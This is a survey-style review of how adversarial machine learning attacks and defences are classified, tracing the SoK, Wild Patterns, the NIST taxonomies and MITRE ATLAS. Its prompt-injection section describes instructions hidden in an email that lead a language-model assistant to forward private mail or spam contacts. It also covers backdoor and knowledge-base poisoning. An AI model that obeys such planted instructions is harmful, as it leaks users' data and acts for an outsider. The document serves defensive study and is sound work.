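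A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose that in a survey about a disease, each person tells the truth with probability one half and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" at random. Someone with the disease says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone without it 25% of the time. Having the disease changes the probability of either answer by a factor of 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, and $\delta = 0$. No single answer proves whether someone has the disease, but if 40% of a large group says "yes", the researcher can estimate that 30% has it. Papernot and colleagues report that a browser's developers used randomized answers of this kind to collect usage statistics.

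The 2006 idea of randomization thus gained a precise purpose. The defender can add noise to the training data, the training objective, the gradients or the predictions, but this reduces accuracy. Noise on predictions must increase with the number of queries, and deep networks need heavy noise because researchers have only loose bounds on how much one record can influence them. Randomization to hinder an attacker who probes the model is less well founded, and Biggio and Roli consider how much harder it makes training a substitute model an open question.

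Papernot and colleagues see a common theme in these first two groups. Robustness requires a model that is not too sensitive to its inputs, and privacy requires a learning algorithm that is not too sensitive to its training data. The definition of differential privacy also implies a limit on poisoning. With $\delta = 0$, an attacker who changes $k$ records can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about 2.7 for ten records but about 22,000 for a hundred, which is no protection. Classifying this guarantee only under privacy would hide its use against a small poisoning attack.

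The last group, fairness and accountability, is less clearly about defence. Fairness overlaps with security when a dishonest data collector manipulates a model into discriminating against a group. One method trains the model against an adversary that tries to infer a sensitive attribute, such as race, from the model's predictions. Accountability means being able to explain a prediction. An explanation can help a defender trace a mistake to the training data, but Papernot and colleagues warn that it can also help an attacker. Methods for finding the inputs a network responds to most strongly are similar to those for finding adversarial examples.

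### Ten principles from computer security

In October 2018, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), by the SoK's first author, proposed classifying defences by ten design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had set out for computer systems in 1975. These replaced the usual divisions by stage and security goal. The table gives six of the principles.

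| Principle | Application to machine learning |
|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | Withhold predictions made with low confidence |
| Open design | Do not rely on hiding the model or its gradients |
| Separation of privilege | Combine models trained on independently collected data |
| Work factor | Compare the attacker's costs with his resources |
| Least common mechanism | Send untrusted queries to a slower but more robust model |
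| Compromise recording | Keep logs that reveal attacks |

Fail-safe defaults also apply to training. A system can discard any new batch of data that changes its performance on held-out examples too much, as the Berkeley group's defence of SpamBayes did with single messages. Papernot acknowledges that an attacker can get around this check by making gradual changes, which is how the "boiling frog" attack on the traffic detector worked.

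An attacker can raise a model's confidence, so confidence is not a reliable reason to accept a prediction. Papernot prefers to check whether the training data support the prediction. One method finds the training examples whose internal representations in the network are closest to those of the new input. If the labels of these examples disagree, the system can refuse to answer.

Under the principle of open design, Papernot argues that hiding a model does little to protect it, since the model can leak and an attacker can imitate it through queries. Gradient masking falls under the same principle, so the secrecy of 2006 has become an example of what to avoid.

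The work factor again raises the game theory question of who moves first. A defender who removes a backdoor acts after the attacker has committed. A company that watermarks its model with a hidden response, so that it can recognize stolen copies, has to commit first, and a thief can then try to remove the watermark. Papernot thinks the defender has the advantage in the first case and the attacker in the second, although the techniques are similar.

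Compromise recording comes closest to Biggio and Roli's reactive branch, which the SoK's grouping lacks. Many logged queries about exact training records within a short time would suggest membership inference. Model theft was harder to detect this way because nobody yet knew how to tell a thief's queries from an ordinary customer's.

These principles are better suited to reviewing a whole system than to assigning each defence to a single category. The nearest-neighbour check, for example, serves two of the ten principles, since it supports fail-safe defaults and makes decisions easier for people to accept. Papernot's larger complaint is that security has no formal goal comparable to differential privacy, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Limits on the norm of a perturbation are precise, but he considers them meaningful only for images.

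## Which categories later surveys and standards kept

In October 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft vocabulary for the field, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. In it, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) merged the schemes of more than a dozen earlier papers, hoping that later standards would use their terms. NIST has since replaced the draft with a new taxonomy, which it has also revised. A standards body has to write for engineers and managers who never followed the arguments over terms, so its choices are good evidence of which categories those readers could use.

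### The 2019 draft

The draft's sources include six of the eight surveys of 2016–2018 and three papers by the Berkeley group. Its glossary has 104 entries, most with a reference. Forty entries cite the 2018 version of the SoK, 30 cite Akhtar and Mian, 27 cite Biggio and Roli, 17 cite Chakraborty and colleagues, and 9 cite Liu and colleagues. None cites Yuan and colleagues. Tabassi and colleagues warn that their references do not indicate who invented a term, but the counts show which surveys they drew on most.

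Later surveys and standards divide attacks by target, technique and knowledge. The targets are points on the SoK's pipeline, such as the sensor, the digital data and the model. The techniques for attacking training rearrange the SoK's ranked attacker capabilities. Data access comes first, followed by poisoning through injection, manipulation or logic corruption. "Causative" and "exploratory" remain only as other names for attacks on training and on trained models, respectively.

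The draft also repeats a mistake about membership inference from Chakraborty and colleagues, who had confused records in the training data with records from the same distribution. Tabassi and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the attack, and their glossary gives both the wrong definition and the right one, joined by "or". The shared mistake is strong evidence of copying, whereas two groups could arrive at the same sensible definition independently.

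Their main structural change was to move integrity, availability and confidentiality from the description of the attacker's goal to a separate dimension, called consequences. Attacks, defences and consequences then match the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts of an ordinary risk assessment. They argue that the result of an attack also depends on the defences, and may not be what the attacker intended. That is true, but it makes attacks harder to classify in advance. The same poisoned emails might ruin one spam filter and have no effect on another that screens its training data, so the same attack would be classified differently in each case.

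Tabassi and colleagues meant to exclude named algorithms from their glossary, but it includes entries for FGSM, JSMA and the one-pixel attack.

In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague pointed out that the NIST draft summarized academic work with a focus on supervised learning and classification. They urged NIST to take a broader view because the taxonomy would help shape policy and research. Their objection to the draft's narrow focus applies equally to most of its sources.

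### The current edition

Oprea and Vassilev's draft of March 2023 formally replaced the 2019 document. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), contains two taxonomies, one for predictive systems such as classifiers and one for generative systems such as chatbots. It shares its main title with the Berkeley group's 2011 paper. The OECD's register of AI policies still described this edition in May 2026.

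| Axis | 2019 draft | Surveys the draft cites | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Kept, as training and testing | Barreno and colleagues for "causative"; Biggio and Roli, and Liu and colleagues, for "exploratory" | Kept, as training and deployment |
| Goal | Renamed "consequences" | Papernot and colleagues, Biggio and Roli; Chakraborty and colleagues for kinds of misclassification | Kept, as the attacker's goal, with misuse added for generative systems |
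| Knowledge | Kept, as black, gray and white box | Akhtar and Mian, Biggio and Roli, Papernot and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues | Kept, with the same three names |
| Capability | Divided among the techniques | Mainly Papernot and colleagues | Kept, as a separate axis |
| Perturbation | Left out of the scheme, but in the glossary | Akhtar and Mian, Biggio and Roli | Left out of the scheme, but discussed under evasion |
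| Algorithm | Kept in part, as single-step, iterative and gradient-free | Akhtar and Mian, Chakraborty and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues | Left out of the scheme, but discussed under evasion |

The 2019 document classed privacy violations as a kind of confidentiality violation, but the 2025 document uses privacy as the general heading and includes model theft under it, because Vassilev and colleagues found that the field mostly used the word that way. They also list attacks that waste a model's time and energy as attacks on availability, which fills one of the cells that Biggio and Roli had left empty.

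Vassilev and colleagues name six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. The attacker may control the training data, the test data, the model, or its source code, or he may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who does not control how training examples are labeled. For instance, someone may be able to submit a malicious file to a service that collects training examples, while antivirus software decides how to label it. The SoK ranks reading the training data as the lowest capability, but Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a source of knowledge, which separates what the attacker can see from what he can change.

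NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy and its 2025 edition both classify an attacker who knows a network's design but not its parameters as gray-box, as Biggio and Roli had proposed. The SoK had called this attacker white-box, while Akhtar and Mian had used black-box. The 2025 edition also covers an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data, a case missing from Biggio and Roli's four settings. Like the SoK's table, it divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. It describes the substitute attack by Papernot and others as using scores, although that attack needed only labels.

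The small perturbation has become less central to the definition of an adversarial example. The 2019 glossary defines an adversarial example as an input with a small, worst-case change. The 2025 glossary requires only that someone modified the input and that the model misbehaves, although the main text still describes adversarial examples as similar to the originals. Neither document includes Yuan and colleagues' categories of false positives and false negatives. The 2025 edition discusses images, sound, text and other types of data separately, but Vassilev and colleagues state that the taxonomy does not depend on the type of data.

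"Targeted" still has two meanings. In the 2025 chapter on evasion, a targeted attack makes the model output a wrong class that the attacker chose. In the chapter on poisoning, it changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. So if Mara wants the company's system to take her for anyone but herself, wearing glasses that fool it is untargeted evasion, but poisoning the training photographs is targeted poisoning. The term "error specificity," which the 2019 glossary adopted from Biggio and Roli, avoids this confusion, but the 2025 glossary omits it.

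Neither Tabassi and colleagues in 2019 nor Vassilev and colleagues in 2025 divided defences into reactive and proactive ones. Tabassi and colleagues listed gradient masking as a way to improve robustness, but warned that an attacker with a substitute model might get round it. Vassilev and colleagues said that attackers had defeated it. They named three defences against evasion that they considered more promising: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely answer after adding random noise to the input.

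### Citation and resemblance

The 2025 edition cites far fewer of the old surveys. For earlier ways of classifying attacks, Vassilev and colleagues cite *Wild Patterns* and a framework by Suciu and colleagues, which they also use for gray-box attacks. They do not cite the SoK, the three main deep-learning surveys or the Berkeley taxonomy papers. They say that an attacker may control the data, the labels, the parameters or the code during training, which resembles the SoK's ladder. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because anyone listing the parts of a training process would arrive at much the same items. Some influence may have come through the 2019 draft, which their series replaced.

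The influence of *Wild Patterns* is better documented. It may extend to accounts of the field's history, since Vassilev and colleagues also credit Biggio's and Szegedy's groups with independent discoveries in 2013. They go back further than Biggio and Roli, citing a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li as an early instance of evasion, but that paper was about corrupted training data and so belongs to the history of poisoning.

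### Two sequels

In 2021, Akhtar, Mian and two colleagues published a sequel covering work since Akhtar and Mian's first survey. Its most useful change to the original scheme is separating physical attacks from real-world attacks, which the first survey put in one chapter. The 2025 NIST edition also discusses physically feasible attacks and real-world attacks separately, but it cites neither survey, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

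*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2023), by Cinà, Biggio, Roli and seven colleagues, covers only poisoning and divides it more finely than *Wild Patterns* had. The 2017 grid had one cell for all poisoning that violates integrity, including backdoors. The sequel separates three kinds of attack, which differ in the inputs that the poisoned model gets wrong:

- Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, causes errors on inputs in general.
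- Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not have to alter later.
- Backdoor poisoning causes errors on inputs that carry the attacker's trigger.

Separating availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning repairs a weakness in the old influence axis, which could not distinguish the dictionary attack on SpamBayes from a backdoor. It also helps defenders. According to Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning usually causes a large fall in accuracy, which ordinary monitoring can detect, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Backdoors have their own defenses, such as trying to reconstruct the trigger, though many of these assume that the trigger has a fixed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues add that only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, a condition Biggio and Roli had applied to all causative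 attacks.

The NIST edition's classification of poisoning explicitly follows this sequel and adds a class for attackers who alter the model directly. Alina Oprea helped write both documents, so NIST's choice shows that the categories were usable in a second setting but doesn't show that an independent group preferred them.

### Attacks as steps in a break-in

MITRE, a research organization that helped write the 2019 draft, maintains a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It is organized like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into computer networks. The main categories are an intruder's objectives at successive steps: gathering information about the target, gaining access, preparing the attack, and eventually causing damage or taking data. Each objective has a list of techniques, and case studies show how attackers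 or researchers combined them.

In one case, researchers trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's email protection system, used the imitation to learn what would get through, and then evaded the real system. In NIST's classification by goal, imitating the system resembles model extraction, which violates privacy, and getting past it is evasion, which violates integrity. ATLAS can record both as one sequence, which is helpful because preventing extraction can stop the attacks that depend on it, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

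In the surveys, the attacker's knowledge is fixed, so an attack is white-box or black-box from the start. In ATLAS, an attack is a sequence of steps during which an intruder acquires knowledge, and a defender can try to prevent this. ATLAS is much less suited to mathematical work, because a proof that a classifier withstands any change up to size $\epsilon$ requires an exact statement of what the attacker may do, which a list of steps does not provide.

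### Prompt injection

Suppose an email program contains a language model that summarizes messages and can send replies. An attacker emails the user and hides an instruction in the message for the model to forward certain emails to the attacker. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's message as text in a single channel. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read, so it may follow the attacker's instruction.

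In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is planted by a third party rather than typed by the user, as it is in direct prompt injection. The index of the 2025 edition lists prompt injection under all four of its goals for attacks on generative systems: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It lists the indirect form under the first three, and which of them applies depends on the hidden text.

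| Instruction hidden in the message | Goal |
|---|---|
| Carry out a long task before answering | Availability |
| Summarize the message falsely | Integrity |
| Send copies of this message to everyone in the address book | Integrity |
| Forward certain emails to the attacker | Privacy |

"Evasion" describes these attacks badly, and the generative taxonomy has no class of that name. Both involve giving an input to a trained model, but evasion makes the model misclassify the input, whereas here the model may interpret the message correctly and still wrongly obey it. There is also no correct label to change and no original message that the attacker must stay close to. Evasion in the old sense may still be part of the attack. If the program has a separate classifier that screens messages for hidden instructions, the attacker has to get past it, as a spammer does with a spam filter.

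"Integrity violation" fits better but is too broad. The SoK defines it as inducing outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing, which covers every row of the table. Vassilev and colleagues define it in much the same way, yet they classify the forwarding of private emails under privacy. They also describe one variant, in which the attacker makes the model coax information out of the user and then leak it, as a blend of integrity and privacy attacks. It seems more accurate to say that prompt injection violates integrity as a means, and that the attacker can then use the misdirected model for any of the other goals.

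The distinction between direct and indirect injection depends on who is attacking whom. In the direct form, the user typically attacks the company that restricted the model, while in the indirect form an outsider often attacks the user. The SoK's 2018 trust model, which includes system providers, consumers and outsiders, could have expressed this distinction, but Vassilev and colleagues do not cite it.

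Even the division between training and deployment becomes less clear. Some chatbots look up documents in a database before they answer, and an attacker can plant a document there that makes them give false answers to certain questions. Researchers call this knowledge-base poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues include it under indirect prompt injection. Their glossary, however, defines poisoning as interference during training, and planting a document involves no training. The attack still resembles poisoning in that the attacker corrupts stored data and waits for someone else's question to trigger the harm.

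The capability axis extends best to generative systems. For these, Vassilev and colleagues added "resource control", the power to change documents or web pages that a model will read. An indirect attacker needs this power whatever his goal, and recognizing it points to a defence. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injections will sometimes succeed and, for example, use several models with different permissions. In an email assistant, the model that reads incoming mail would not have permission to send any.

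### What attackers actually do

The 2025 NIST edition also contains evidence against the field's usual threat models. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, had argued that research and practice were far apart. One of its authors, Hyrum Anderson, later co-wrote the NIST edition, which repeats one of the paper's case studies. In that study, a commercial detector of phishing websites examined images of web pages and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the optimization methods common in academic catalogues.

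However, the sample favours this conclusion because it contained only images about which the detector was uncertain. A maximum-confidence attack would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the image would never have reached the analysts. The study shows that simple attacks were common among the uncertain cases, but it cannot rule out sophisticated ones.

Attackers in other incidents also cared about getting through, not about keeping the change small, much as Gilmer and colleagues had predicted in 2018. ID.me, which verifies people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Prosecutors said a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Real poisoning attacks have also been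 crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

However, the complaint by Rando and colleagues about language models suggests that threat models become less precise as they become more realistic, and that a better taxonomy would not remove this conflict.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend them as a way to test systems against the worst case. The record of failed defences supports this view. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Those defences had looked sound because earlier tests were weaker. Attacks that assume full knowledge and exact gradients can therefore be a good test of a defence, even if few criminals have such access.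 They are a poor guide to which attacks a company should expect first, and the incident reports are more useful for that than any of the academic schemes.
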